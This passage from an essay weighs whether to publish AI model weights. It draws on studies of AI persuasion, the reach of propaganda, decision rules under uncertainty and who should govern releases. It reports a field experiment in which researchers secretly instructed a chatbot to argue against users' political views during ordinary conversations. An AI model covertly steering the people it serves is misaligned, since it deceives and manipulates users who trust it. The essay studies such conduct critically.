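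In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their advantage came from the amount of information they could deliver. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

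AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Open weights would weaken that control, but they would also make the technique available to people like CopyCop's operators.

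### The problem of finding an audience

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the audience. Sceptics reply that a propagandist has to find one. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* is an essay built on a simple relationship:

total effect = number of people reached × average change per person

Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If a better model doubles a message's average effect on each reader, but a cruder message reaches 50 times as many people, the cruder message has 25 times the total effect. This fits the record of the operations that OpenAI caught, most of which failed because hardly anyone saw their posts.

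The best test of the sceptics' view so far is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, let registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject. A third group received no persuasion.

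Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason was that four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who received the covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than a proper debate. The covert group also found the chatbot more biased and was less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

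Velez and colleagues, however, tested the case of a company that secretly steers its own users. A propagandist with a downloaded model has no captive users, but he can seek out people who are already arguing about politics and pose as one of them. The chatbot's instructions were also deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained it to persuade.

Together, the experiments give little reason to think that today's text generators could devastate a political system, which is Koplin's condition for his strongest conclusion. The harm could still matter, since a shift of one point can decide a close election. The argument about audiences is much less reassuring for fraud, because a swindler needs only a few victims. The donation experiment is more relevant to fraud, although giving part of a £1 bonus to a real charity is very different from handing over one's savings.

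### Two rules, two verdicts

Nobody knows these harms precisely, so a developer also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Koplin discusses several. One is to prefer options whose outcomes vary less. Another is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the option with the highest total. A precautionary rule gives serious harms more weight than expected utility does, so it can lead to a different choice.

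In an invented case, a developer can either publish a model's weights or only host the model. Publishing would bring researchers and small businesses 10 more units of benefit than hosting. There is a 98% chance that the extra misuse would do 2 units of harm, and a 2% chance that it would do 300, for example because a covert campaign changes the result of an election.

expected utility of publishing = 10 − (0.98 × 2) − (0.02 × 300) = 2.04

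The result is positive, so the developer should publish. Now suppose that a precautionary rule counts the serious harm double:

precautionary value of publishing = 10 − (0.98 × 2) − 2 × (0.02 × 300) = −3.96

Under this rule, the developer should keep the model on its own servers. The two rules lead to different conclusions from the same facts.

Doubling is arbitrary, and Koplin does not say how cautious the rule should be. But the expected utility calculation looks more exact than it is. If the chance of the serious harm is 3% instead of 2%, the first total falls to −0.94 and the verdict changes, yet no one can tell a 2% risk of a stolen election from a 3% one. Koplin therefore suggests that precaution may be most useful where probabilities are unknown.

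Someone whose worst fear is a company or government controlling all the persuasive AI could also use the precautionary rule to argue for publishing. A very strict version of the rule, which forbids anything that might end in disaster, would rule out both publishing and secrecy.

Both rules favor publication once an equally good model is public. The disaster is then about as likely whatever the developer does, so it no longer affects the comparison, and publishing is better by at least 8 units. Shevlane and Dafoe would object to this step, because they want researchers to ignore what others are about to publish and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each developer can excuse its own release by pointing to the next developer, and the field becomes reckless. Their argument is a good reason for restraint when a model can do something new and only a few developers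 are close to matching it, but a poor reason to withhold an average text generator in 2026, because no agreement can recall the models that people have already downloaded.

Adding up benefits and harms also hides who gains and who loses. Researchers and companies receive much of the benefit from open weights, while the harm falls on people targeted for their votes or savings. Koplin lists this unfairness among the things a total leaves out, and it is a reason not to let developers decide alone.

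### Who should decide

Researchers understand their models best, and some bioethicists think that scientists can regulate themselves if they do so in good faith. Others reply that scientists know little about security and advance their careers by publishing. Written principles may not help much either. Koplin cites an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill in which technology professionals responded to ethical problems in much the same way whether or not they had seen their profession's code of ethics. Companies can do better than individuals. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for possible abuse before releasing it, but a company has a conflict of interest when it reviews its own product.

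Governments have legal authority and know more about hostile states, but Koplin worries that officials would underrate the benefits of risky research. Text generators raise a further problem, because governments produce propaganda themselves and dislike some true statements, as the gaps in Chinese models' answers about China suggest.

President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary evaluation of the most advanced models and early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #171*, considered this prior restraint on releases in all but name and tentatively supported it. However, he objected to giving so much responsibility to the National Security Agency and to classifying the tests. Some tests may need to be secret, but outsiders then cannot check the government's grounds for restricting a model.

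Koplin leans towards a mixed panel of officials, computer scientists, security experts and ethicists. This seems the best of the three options for a model with abilities that no public model has. Whittlestone and Ovadya think that an established process would make such decisions more legitimate and stop laboratories from citing misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. To achieve that, a panel would have to publish its reasons, and it should probably include people who speak for the likely victims, such as election officials and consumer groups.

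Such a panel would also need more power than the biosecurity board, which can only advise, and it would have to work quickly. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a panel that spent six months reviewing a text generator could, like Szilard, still be debating when someone else publishes.
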